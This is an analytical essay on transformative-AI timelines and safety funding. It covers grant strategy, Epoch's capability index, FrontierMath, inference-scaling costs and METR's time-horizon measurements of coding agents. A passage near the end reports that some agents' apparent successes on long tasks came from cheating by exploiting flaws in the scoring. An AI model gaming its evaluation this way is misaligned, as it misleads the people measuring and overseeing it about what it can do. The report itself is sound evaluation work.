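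The Astralis Foundation, a smaller grantmaker, comes closer to arguing from timelines. In autumn 2026, it and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make the transition to advanced AI safe. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, has a section headed "The window is closing" and promises final decisions within eight weeks. The foundation evidently thinks these countries must act soon, but either a loss of influence or the early arrival of AI could leave them too little time.

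### Giving now or later

A funder who expects transformative AI soon has reason to prefer projects that finish soon. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a funder can pay for one of two projects to prepare for transformative AI. The first takes two years and does 100 units of good, and the second takes ten years and does 150. Each project is worthless unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives, which will be either in 2030 or after 2040.

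| Project | Expected good if the chance of arrival in 2030 is 20% | Expected good if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 100 | 100 |
| Ten-year project | 80% of 150 = 120 | 50% of 150 = 75 |

The funder should pick the ten-year project if the chance is 20% and the two-year project if it is 50%. The better choice changes when the chance reaches one in three. But a ten-year project that did 250 units of good would be the better choice in both cases, with expected values of 200 and 125 units. Moving from 20% to 50% changes the decision only when the ten-year project would do between 1.25 and 2 times as much good as the two-year project.

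Oehlsen's hedge makes sense in these terms because the two-year project does 100 units of good no matter when AI arrives. A funder who chooses it and is wrong about the date still does that much good, but misses out on any extra good the longer project would have done.

That loss can be large. A funder in 2019 who insisted on results within two years might well have turned down what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that was then a side project of some people at Stanford. Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 that year, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes in about 100 people at a time, more than once a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

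Saving the money is much like choosing the ten-year project. Investments that grow 7% a year roughly double in ten years, so $100 million saved until 2036 could pay for about $200 million of work. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the work worthless, the expected value of saving is $160 million, which beats spending $100 million now. If the chance is 50%, the expected value falls to $100 million, and saving has no advantage over spending now.

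This calculation assumes that a dollar will do as much good in 2036 as it does now. It may do less if other donors are about to give billions, because they will fund the best projects first. That argument favours giving now even if the chance of transformative AI arriving early is 20%. According to Reid, Coefficient Giving's modelling suggests that global health funders do the most good when they spread their money over time, so that each year's best opportunities get funded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, applied the same logic to his own donations in December 2025.

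The example is also too simple. A ten-year project may produce useful results in its third year, and better AI might help researchers finish it in five. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the two-year project may also finish too late. A funder who takes both early and late arrival seriously has good reason to fund some short projects and some long ones, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving does.

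### The risks of moving quickly

Faster approval leaves fewer chances to catch mistakes and may give outsiders less to check. Coefficient Giving has sometimes published its doubts. When it hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal grants in 2015, it wrote that he might be too inexperienced. Berger now considers him one of its great successes. Oehlsen explained how staff decide faster, but did not say what they would publish about their decisions. Other donors and critics have a reasonable interest in seeing why a funder commits $352 million in a month.

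Oehlsen replies that the new system leaves more decisions to the people who know most about each grant. Staff removed steps that added delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. Oehlsen also expects to keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, and puts doing good ahead of giving out money. Berger's account of the early grants gives this quicker approach some support, because several of the organisations that later mattered most looked unpromising at first, and the funder might have decided against them after a longer investigation.

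That defence works better for small grants. A mistake with MATS in 2019 would have cost $250,000, and the grant to Resolution is 640 times as large. Oehlsen described the approval process for a typical grant, but the largest ones may well get more scrutiny. If they don't, the time saved hardly seems worth the risk, since a second month of checking is a small delay for an organisation meant to last for years.

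A fast expansion also leaves grantees exposed if the money stops. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) worries that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) defines a crash as roughly an 80% fall in the leading companies' valuations or revenue within two years. A commenter on Chen's questions reported that Claude put the chance of such a crash at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

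Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI had stalled. The argument has some merit, since funders would be richest when AI was advancing fastest and safety work was most urgent. But share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving, and a charity that had tripled its staff would then have to lay people off when their work was needed.

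### Whether funders add independent evidence

Berger and Oehlsen's change of mind was mostly not independent of the forecasters', so it counts for less as evidence. Berger relied partly on METR's measurements of task length, and so did the AI Futures Project when it shortened its timelines a month later. Treating the two changes as separate confirmations would count some of the same data twice.

Coefficient Giving also funds some of the people whose work it reads. Besides the grant to Epoch AI, its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist. Some contributors to the debate have also worked for the funder. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about what Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI", helped recommend the Epoch grant. Tom Davidson, who responded to METR's November report, worked at Coefficient Giving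 until 2025. Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI most forecasters start from, co-founded the organisation. He now works at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

People in such a small circle can persuade one another of the same mistaken view. Transformer, a publication funded mostly by Coefficient Giving, warns of groupthink among AI safety organisations and their likely donors at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding, and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Yet it also offers new donors custom portfolios of recommended grants, and those who accept will add money to the field but little independent judgement.

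There is little sign, though, that forecasters shorten their timelines to please the funder. Greenblatt lengthened his in August 2025, and three months later his employer, Redwood, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's scores and METR's measurements are public, so sceptics can check them. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but Epoch AI accepts funding from large AI companies.

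The funders' financial interests are harder to assess. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name it. If the nonprofit funds grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, the budget for those grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

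Coefficient Giving has a stricter rule for its own investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will pass any equity it receives directly to a malaria charity to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The rule applies to future equity, so it doesn't settle the question of the Anthropic stake.

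Coefficient Giving also hopes to advise new donors. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Owning shares in an AI company could make someone too ready to believe that AI will soon transform the economy. Running an AI safety programme could do the same, because the work matters more if the danger is close. But Moskovitz has said publicly that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which someone trying to protect the value of the shares would be unlikely to say. Berger's change of mind deserves somewhat more weight than a long-time believer's view, because he was sceptical at first and admits that his earlier expectations were wrong. Even so, he mostly draws on evidence that anyone can examine directly.

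## Faster progress on general capability tests and in mathematics

Alexander Berger changed his mind partly because of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. By this measure, the best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. In 2026 AI also began solving famous open problems in mathematics, which hardly any forecasters had expected so soon. Both results are less directly linked to transformative AI than they seem.

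### How one index covers many tests

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful only for a while. Very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%, so it can rank only the models in between. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A test hard enough to rank today's models could barely have distinguished between those of 2022.

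Epoch's solution, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to link tests through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

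A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores. In late 2025 the data covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Each ten-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about seven, even though the last one adds only ten percentage points to the score. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test is therefore about as large an advance in ability as a rise from 10% to 20%.

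A steeper rise in ECI means that the odds of success on a typical test are multiplying faster, but not necessarily that AI is becoming useful twice as fast. No ECI score marks the arrival of transformative AI. A single score can also hide uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

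### The change of slope in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the record score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

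A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch penalised it for its extra complexity. The bent line still beat the straight one in 90% of the resampled datasets on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. That is fairly good evidence of a speedup for a dataset of just 17 points, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. Epoch also hadn't tried a smooth curve that steepens continuously.

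Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of ability. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

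The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speedup; a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setup that AI companies have not focused on in training. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its fitted lines also show the first reasoning models starting almost five points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The earlier analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could only account for a jump by placing the bend too early. This may explain why it put the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

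Forecast dates depend heavily on whether progress follows a faster straight line or a curve that keeps steepening. On the straight line, 2027 brings the same amount of progress as 2025 did. Record scores stayed close to the line until at least June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 is about the line's value for mid-September.

Then Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's September trend line had projected about 168 by then, with a 90% range that reached roughly 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. But Epoch had just changed its statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and scores from before and after the change may not match exactly. The new version is also sensitive to the treatment of perfect scores, according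 to Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. In the formula above, no ability produces an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch has to trim perfect scores slightly, and the amount trimmed probably matters most for the strongest models.

A single model above the trend would be weak evidence of acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model seemed to represent six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's version.

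### Hard known questions and new results

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In terms of odds, that is a change from three to two against the model getting a problem right to about sixteen to one in its favour. The same month, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. (A problem counts as solved here if any AI has answered it correctly at least once, which is easier than one model solving them all.)

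Many forecasters would have expected AI to stall when it moved from questions with known answers to open problems, which may need an idea that nobody has had. Todd thought the gap between the two might be large, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

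Todd says two other mistakes led him to forecast progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also read scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain, which makes a low score look much further from a high one than it is. Guessing halfway was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. Expecting a gap between known and new results was a more basic error, because it concerned what kind of thing AI could do. Forecasters who relied on that argument should now give it less weight in other fields too.

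How much less depends on why the gap was small, and nobody has established that. One plausible reason is that mathematicians can state an open problem exactly and a computer can check a proof line by line. A model can then try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail, much as it does in training. Mathematics also needs no laboratory. In most other research, people have to decide which questions are worth asking, run slow or expensive experiments and judge ambiguous results. AI's mathematical results are strong evidence that it can find new ideas, but they provide little evidence about whether it can do those other parts of the job.

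### Do the scores exaggerate progress?

AI companies know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them. Test questions also leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that contamination can distort an estimated rate of progress while barely changing the ranking of models. Zhu estimated model quality from benchmark scores, using a method similar to Epoch's, to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling. Excluding the benchmarks suspected of contamination produced a nearly identical ranking, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an original estimate of 0.73.

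ECI could have the same weakness, because its slope depends on the distances between models as well as their order. The index ranks models sensibly, but its estimate of the speedup could still be too large or too small. Contamination can't explain everything, though, because the speedup also appears in METR's time horizons, which Epoch found had accelerated by 40% in October 2024, and no model could have memorised the solution to a previously unsolved problem.

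Saturation is a different difficulty, because once the best models score nearly 100% on most tests, their place on the scale depends on the few they still fail. Epoch keeps adding harder tests in response, and open problems are a good source. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham introduced a test of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and each problem is stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. For a while, this removes both the ceiling on scores and the risk of contamination, but it moves the measurement even further towards work that a computer can check.

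That bias is the more serious problem for forecasts of transformative AI. All three measures on which Epoch found a speedup lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. In November 2026 it tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on ECI, on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

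AI might still change the world quickly without being good at everything. Programming is a large part of AI research, and an AI that greatly sped up that research could help build successors with the missing skills. A bias towards checkable tasks is almost an advantage when forecasting the Automated Coder, because that milestone mostly involves such tasks. Epoch's test of its own work is more relevant than the index to forecasts of when AI could do 95% of remote jobs.

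### Better models or longer answers?

Reasoning models can use far more compute per answer than older models, and Toby Ord argues that most of the recent gains came from this extra compute. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for the extra compute each time a model gives a longer answer. If progress depends on ever longer answers, it should slow when they become too expensive.

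In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the older model he believed Anthropic had built it from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against answer length and measured how far the older model fell below the resulting line. That gap is what reinforcement learning added at the same answer length, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

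| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These results cover one pair of models from the start of the reasoning era. The split is also somewhat artificial, because answers 30 times as long would have helped much less if the training had not taught the model to use them well.

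Ord makes a bigger claim about future progress in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could manage such increases only because they were starting from almost none. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the estimate relies mainly on a published OpenAI chart with few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. Better training methods have probably improved the returns since then.

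Epoch's main reply is that a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, later measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

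Zhu finds a much slower decline in prices than Roodman. Quality-adjusted prices per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The two findings probably differ partly because Roodman tracks the cheapest model that can reach an old standard, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Falling prices for older abilities don't show whether the newest ones are affordable.

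It helps to compare an AI's cost on a task with what a person would charge for it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a higher AI cost isn't a warning sign if the model is doing a larger task, since a person would charge more for that too. Only a rise in the AI's cost relative to the person's would suggest that companies are buying progress unsustainably.

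METR's data show no such rise. When a model succeeds at a task near the length it can complete half the time, it typically costs about 3% of what a person would. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the task length that models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. The 3% figure may be too low, because models probably succeed most often on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but this bias wouldn't necessarily hide an upward trend.

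Ord had concluded from METR's results that AI's hourly cost was rising steeply, but his method overstates that cost. He divided the budget a model needs to reach its maximum time horizon by the length of that horizon, although the budget also has to cover much longer tasks. GPT-5 typically completed tasks of one to two hours for $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

The evidence so far suggests that Ord is right about where the first reasoning models got their gains but probably wrong that rising costs will soon stop progress. Because AI costs 3% as much as a person, companies could spend about 30 times more per task before the two cost the same. They can't increase spending this way indefinitely, so forecasters should expect the trend to slow if AI's cost starts to rise relative to a person's.

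## Longer software tasks and usable coding agents

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It is easier to picture than an index score, which may be why so many arguments for shorter timelines start from it. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In late 2025, coding agents also began finishing some projects far longer than their measured horizons, which surprised even forecasters who followed the measurements closely.

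### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The quickest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A computer can score every task.

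To time the tasks, METR hired software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that gives it tools for the job. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a curve to the results:

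chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is five hours and β is 0.86. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 25-hour task. It has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

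A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can get shorter when the model improves on long tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit short and long tasks separately.

### The readings and the doubling time

In the original results, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across 12 leading models, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). o3 was well above the trend line, so Kwa and colleagues suspected that progress had sped up since 2024.

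METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the previous version. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time of AI models' time horizons since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024.

Much of this revision came from changing the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but these changes show how much the recent doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was shorter than the original seven months.

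The table gives the main readings. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1. Cotra, a METR researcher, gives the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and METR published the reading for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
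| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide, but the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would hardly change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks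 to stronger testers, which would also distort the doubling time.

Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years probably reflects little gain in ability. The growth since then is harder to dismiss. The horizon rose from o3's two hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in less than ten months, doubling about every four months.

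### What METR does now that its tasks are too short

By February 2026 the best models failed too few tasks for their time horizons to be measured precisely. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The data could barely distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 50. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

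More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and time. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates how long these tasks take, it will also misjudge how fast the newest models are improving.

METR has therefore begun to combine tests with other evidence. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but couldn't find one (METR, 2026). It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success to focus on.

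METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly through a test of AI research skill, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. A judgment like this gives forecasters no number to extrapolate. It also depends more on the developer, which could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

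METR updated the graph on 20 November 2026, using public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, the models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports.

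### From a horizon to a date

The simplest way to get a date from the graph is to assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so reaching it would take 7.4 doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven.

Those dates are based on a 50% success rate, but Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is 80% reliability on one-year tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it was about 2.4 hours in February 2026 and would have to double 9.7 times to reach a work-year.

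| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at four months per doubling | Date at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2.4 hours (80% success) | 9.7 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 5.3 hours (low end of the 50% interval) | 8.6 | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 66 hours (high end of the 50% interval) | 4.9 | Autumn 2027 | End of 2028 |

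Forecasts depend more on the doubling time than on whether a model's current horizon is 10 hours or 15. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is twelve times the bottom, but at four months per doubling, horizons grow that much in little more than a year. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the forecast date by almost two years.

The November update favours the faster rate. Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours, about a work week, by September, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. A seven-month doubling time gives only 24 hours. This is only a rough confirmation because METR had changed the tasks again.

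In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and thought 40 hours would be unusually high. After Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Judging by the update's horizon of about a work week in November, her first forecast was too low and her second may be too high. Kwa and colleagues had expected AI to reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.6's measured level, AI would reach them in spring 2027.

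Doublings may not keep taking the same amount of time. Greenblatt expects them to get easier, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working on a task of almost any length. Cotra makes a related argument based on how people divide work. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one small error, but they can split a month-long project fairly well, and they almost have to split a year-long one. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

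It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean in practice. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't distinguish an AI that could do a year's work alone from one that would need regular advice from a manager.

### Agents that finished projects

A coding agent is an AI model with software that lets it read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, both from late 2025, performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. He didn't think this was much evidence by itself, since some models are bound to improve more than others. But in February Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even though he had raised them.

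Greenblatt also tried the agents on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, according to Redwood Research's account of his 2026 update. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the agents then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to or beat a commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

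Others got similar results. Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, with almost no human help. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that current agents can complete such tasks even when the work would take a person weeks.

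All these jobs are easy and cheap to check. An agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this thousands of times, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the project. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had underestimated how much these two advantages would help in combination. He had expected the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is six work weeks, near the bottom of his own range of one month to several years.

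The agents did much worse when they needed good ideas. Greenblatt gave them an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, and the agents made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. When he tried to automate his own safety research, the main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made questionable choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't.

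For this reason, his experiments are stronger evidence about the Automated Coder than about the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI companies can use such agents to build internal tools and to write faster versions of experiments that someone has already specified. But most of their research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try. Greenblatt expected that great skill at easily checked tasks would speed up research moderately before something else held it back. He thought AI was still several years from matching top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments. He also noted that much progress comes from fairly uninspired research, so agents like fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still make a large difference.

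### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's testers had never seen the code before, so they resembled new employees or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times predicted. By that measure, 12 hours of a newcomer's work might take somebody who knows the project 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. The comparison covered few problems, but it is a good reason not to equate a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

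The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, unlike most jobs. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the original set, although they improved on them at a similar rate. METR has since found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole and not just by automatic tests. Longer tasks aren't always harder for models, either. On a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

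A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, and the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. When METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, then just over two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails, and a user may not know in advance which those are. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at a 99% success rate, because doing so would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

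METR found that some of the agents' apparent successes on long tasks came from cheating, such as exploiting flaws in the scoring. Its staff review suspicious runs and correct the scores, but any undetected cheating would make the estimated time horizons too long.

Horizons outside software can be far shorter. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If they grow at the same rate as software horizons, doubling every four months, they are about two years behind. Any gap that stays the same size delays the date by a fixed amount. The contractors' slower pace, for instance, would add 9 to 17 months.

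The gap between benchmark tasks and real work would be a bigger problem for short timelines if it kept growing, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. He compared the 80%-success time horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies was only two or three times, with no sign of rapid growth.

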